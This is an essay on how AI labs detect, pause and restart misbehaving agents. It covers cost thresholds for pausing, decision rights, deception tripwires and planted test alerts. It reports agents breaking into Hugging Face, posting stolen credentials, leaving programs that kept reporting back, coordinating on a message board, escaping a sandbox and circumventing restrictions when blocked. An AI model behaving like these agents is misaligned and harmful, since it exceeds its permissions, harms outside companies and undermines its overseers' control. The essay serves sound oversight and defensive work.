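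Detection and judgement therefore take up nearly all the time. If the alert takes up to 30 minutes and the responders take another 30, agents could continue for about an hour. Some of the events in July happened faster than that. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, agents posted Hugging Face credentials on their message board 26 minutes after they first obtained the company's internal data.

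Refusing a model's requests also doesn't stop programs that the agent has already started. During the break-in, agents left programs on Hugging Face's servers that kept reporting back every few minutes, and one agent posted on the message board that another's programs were blocking its work. After pausing the agents, responders still have to find such programs and cancel any credentials the agents obtained.

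### When nobody answers the page

A rule for responders has no effect if they miss the page. OpenAI is working on a system that would terminate an evaluation if the paged staff don't respond within "a short period of time", though it doesn't specify how long. Its long-term goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

Automatic shutdown suits alerts that are rarely false. OpenAI is adding tripwires based on deception to its research systems. A common one is a fake password that no legitimate task requires. An agent that uses it has almost certainly gone beyond its task, so there is little reason to wait for a person. An alert based on a monitor's interpretation of an agent's intentions is a weaker reason to stop work automatically, but it may be good enough when nobody is available to check.

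Pausing an agent is also a less drastic default than terminating it. If the system saves the agent's state, a false alarm only delays the work, and investigators can examine the agent as it was when it stopped.

Control Room applies the same principle to its own failures. If it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all the requests it covers until service returns, so an agent could not keep running by disabling it. However, a fault in this one system could stop all of OpenAI's frontier research at once.

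### What a pause has to be worth

Responders can compare the expected benefit of a pause with its cost. Let p be the chance that the alert is genuine, H the harm that a pause would prevent if it is, and C the cost of pausing. They should pause when

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H

Suppose a pause costs $50,000 in idle computers and delayed work, and would prevent $20 million of harm if the alert is real. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real exceeds 50,000 / 20,000,000 = 0.25%, so responders should pause even if they are 99% sure that it is false. Both amounts are invented. OpenAI has described its own pauses as very costly but has not published a figure.

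H includes only the harm that stopping now would prevent. If an agent has already copied a database to an outside server, stopping it may prevent little further harm, and cancelling the stolen passwords may matter more.

Responders can also use the threshold to work out how much evidence they need to clear an alert. If 10% of alerts of a given type are genuine, the odds that one is genuine start at 1 to 9 and have to fall to 1 to 399. Responders then need evidence that is about 44 times as likely to appear when the alert is false as when it is genuine. If only 0.4% are genuine, as in the illustrative fleet, the evidence needs to be only 1.6 times as likely. A colleague's remark that this evaluation often sets off alarms might be enough in the second case but not in the first.

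### Ten severe alerts a day

At ten alerts a day, pausing for every one would cost $182.5 million a year. If one alert a year is genuine, the pauses would prevent $20 million of harm. Each alert would have a 1 in 3,650 chance of being genuine, or about 0.027%, which is roughly a ninth of the threshold. With one genuine alert a year, this policy pays for itself only up to 400 alerts a year, or slightly more than one a day.

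The 30-minute check makes a large difference. Suppose it clears 90% of false alerts and mistakenly clears 5% of genuine ones.

| Policy | Pauses a year | Cost of pauses | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause for every alert | 3,650 | $182.5 million | $20 million |
| Check first, then pause if the alert is not cleared | 366 | $18.3 million | $19 million |

The second policy barely breaks even, and the table doesn't count the harm done during the check or the time of three teams, who could spend up to five hours a day on these alerts.

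Frequent false stops may also change how responders judge alerts. A responder who stops a training run for nothing has to explain it to the colleagues who lost a day's work, while one who wrongly clears an alert will often never find out. After a few dozen false stops, a responder might start to accept explanations that would not have been convincing in the first week. Managers could easily misread a fall in pauses from 366 a year to 40, because the responders might have become either better at recognising false alerts or careless.

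Companies can also respond to false stops by removing the stop, much as many security teams switch off automatic responses they don't trust.

Making pauses cheaper is a better solution. If agents could resume where they left off and a pause cost $5,000 instead of $50,000, the threshold for pausing would drop to 0.025%. Pausing for all 3,650 alerts would then cost about $18 million, slightly less than the harm prevented, and nobody would have to clear alerts in a hurry.

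### How much of the fleet to pause

The least disruptive pause stops a single run. OpenAI describes a monitor for long tasks that can pause one session and ask the user to review it, and the user can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, explains that a monitor can stop a conversation even though a flag means only that the agent's actions need review. Pausing before anyone has confirmed a problem is reasonable at this scale because a false alarm delays one user by a few minutes.

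A wider pause has to be worth its additional cost. The costs in the table are invented. Each wider pause in the table would prevent another $20 million of harm if the suspicion that prompted it is right.

| What to pause | Total cost | Suspicion that justifies it | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flagged run | $500 | This run is doing serious harm | 0.0025% |
| All runs that share its task or service | $50,000 | A common cause affects the other runs in the group | 0.25% |
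| The whole fleet | $2 million | The cause extends beyond the group | 10% |

The scope of a pause should therefore depend on the strength of the evidence for a common cause. In the earlier example of a tampered tool, ten independent anomalies raised the odds of tampering to about 1 to 10, a chance of 9%. That would easily justify pausing every run that used the tool. Pausing the whole fleet would require a 10% chance that the cause extended beyond those runs, and anomalies among runs that used one tool provide little evidence about that. If tampering should have affected all 1,000 runs in a group but only ten showed anomalies, the chance of tampering would be far below the 0.25% needed to justify pausing even that group.

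It can be hard to tell which runs belong to the group. OpenAI is developing tools that let responders halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or type of evaluation. In July 2026, halting only the main research model would have missed the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and halting only ExploitGym would have missed the training runs in which agents first left each other notes. These agents all used the package server, so responders also need a quick way to list every run that has used a particular service.

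It would be safer to pause the agents before disconnecting the service. Disconnecting it takes one action and affects every user of it, but agents that are still running would be unable to finish their tasks. In both companies' incidents, the agents that looked for ways around restrictions were ones that had been blocked.

OpenAI's response went well beyond one evaluation. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters for all runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. In mid-August, many workloads involving the Astra model were still on hold, and OpenAI was giving safety and alignment work priority in the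 move to new, more secure environments.

In late September, Ruiz reported in *Did OpenAI lose control?* that OpenAI had paused training a second time after agents escaped a sandbox and probed government websites. Developers may therefore have to plan for more than one pause of this size a year.

### Who can stop the agents and who can restart them

Before the Hugging Face break-in, staff in different groups saw parts of the problem, and OpenAI's new response plan is partly meant to fix that. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a required response for each level of severity. Examples include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and circumvention of another company's security controls. An internal team saw the first two in late May, when agents used a message board and reached the internet. With such a list, the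 team would not have had to decide whether what it saw was a security matter.

The plan will also specify who makes five kinds of decision:

- pausing or terminating the activity
- isolating systems
- imposing other containment measures
- coordinating notifications to outsiders who may be affected
- approving a restart

The 30-minute rule pages three teams but doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. The research team may want to save a run that the security team wants to stop. Suppose each team, judging independently, would call for a pause in 60% of genuine cases and 5% of false ones.

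| Who has to agree to a pause | Genuine cases paused | False cases paused |
|---|---|---|
| Any one team | 94% | 14% |
| Two of the three | 65% | 0.7% |
| All three | 22% | 0.01% |

When a pause would cause little disruption compared with the possible harm, any one of the teams should be able to order it. Requiring agreement makes more sense for a fleet-wide pause, if the teams can decide quickly. When three teams are paged, each may also leave the problem to the others, as the agents did in the experiments on diffusion of responsibility. Each page should therefore name one person who has to decide if nobody else does.

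Restarting calls for the opposite rule, so one team's unresolved objection should be enough to delay it. The agents are already stopped, and there is usually time to hear from everyone. Whoever approves the restart should write down what caused the incident, what has changed, and what the monitors would show if the repair had failed. If someone had been required to write down the cause on 7 July 2026, they might have discovered that nobody had explained why the agents kept attacking the server.

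All three teams need the same record to make these decisions. It should list the agents, model versions, tasks and services involved, the explanation the responders accepted, and how sure they were of it. It should also include observations that nobody considered an incident at the time, such as the May sighting. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, covers tracking and investigation as well as disclosure. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process for reporting safety issues inside the company. A responder with 30 minutes needs rough notes they can search, while polished reports help outsiders learn from a case weeks later.

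In Anthropic's published measures, the decision comes at a different point. Its classifier for escapes from test environments blocks an action before anyone has judged the alert. After its October review, Anthropic suspended live internet access broadly but didn't stop the agents, so work that didn't need the internet could continue. Anthropic did not pause training that summer as OpenAI did, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported in August that Anthropic saw no need to.

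### Testing the reviewers

A company can use tests with known answers to check whether responders are clearing alerts skilfully or carelessly. OpenAI already tests its monitors this way.

Airports test their screeners with a method called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then reveals that it was artificial. This gives supervisors a score and screeners immediate feedback. It also makes threats appear on the screen more often, which should reduce misses. Its effect on the detection of real bombs is hard to measure because so few pass through checkpoints. The laboratory experiments on rare targets are only indirect evidence.

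Each artificial threat takes up a screener's time and can hold up the line. If the pictures come from a small collection or look pasted in, screeners may learn to recognise them as tests without getting better at recognising threats.

Tests in security operations centers can create a lot of noise, as the undocumented test scanner at the supercomputing centre did. If reviewers see many tests, they may start to assume that any strange alert is another test, and could then give a genuine alert less attention.

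To limit this, someone outside the review team should keep a list of all planted alerts, and reviewers should treat every alert as real until they have recorded a decision. The list-keeper can then reveal the test before a reviewer wakes a senior colleague or stops a training run. It may be worth letting a drill continue to a real pause a few times a year, because otherwise nobody knows whether the pause works. At $50,000 each, four of these drills would cost $200,000.

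Routine tests can take much less work. Five planted alerts a day would add 1% to the illustrative fleet's queue and take 100 minutes to review. They would also raise the share of alerts that deserve escalation from 0.4% to 1.3%. If reviewers caught 80 of the 100 alerts planted over 20 days, the true detection rate would probably be between 72% and 88%. That estimate is precise enough to reveal a serious problem in the team but not to rank its 21 reviewers, because each would have seen only about five planted alerts.

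The planted alerts also need to vary in difficulty. Copies of last year's incident would mainly test memory. Some planted alerts should resemble a familiar nuisance alert, because reviewers who rely on recognition are most likely to miss those, and others should come from incidents whose evidence is spread across several reviewers.

### Measures better than alert counts

OpenAI's staff investigated all three security alerts that preceded the discovery in July 2026, so a chart of alerts handled would have shown a perfect record for those three. But about eight weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board in late May and 20 July, when responders connected their agents to Hugging Face.

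| Measure | How to obtain it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time to link related alerts | Plant several weak alerts with one cause among different reviewers, and time how long it takes until someone connects them in the shared record | Teams that close each alert sensibly but miss the incident |
| Share of planted incidents found | Count the incidents that reviewers escalate, separately for each type and severity | Careless clearing, or a type of incident that nobody recognises |
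| Performance during a surge | Plant similar incidents on quiet days and during bursts of alerts, then compare detection and delay | A team that copes only with an ordinary load |

The team should measure the time to link alerts from when the second related alert arrives, because nobody could have connected them earlier. It should also count the planted groups that reviewers never connected, because an average over only the groups they connected would look better if they started missing the hard ones.

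Surges are the hardest to test because they are rare. A company would need about 80 planted alerts in each condition to reliably distinguish a detection rate of 80% on quiet days from one of 60% during a surge. It could plant the surge alerts over several real surges, or replay an old surge to reviewers in a scheduled exercise. An exercise gives cleaner results, but reviewers who know they are in one will probably pay closer attention than they would at the end of a night shift.

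Reviewers can score perfectly on planted incidents by escalating everything, so the company also has to track false stops. Investigators should recheck a sample of the severe alerts that responders cleared within the 30 minutes, to see whether the permission the responders cited covered what the agent did. Severe alerts, unlike routine ones, should be few enough for investigators to recheck a large share of them.
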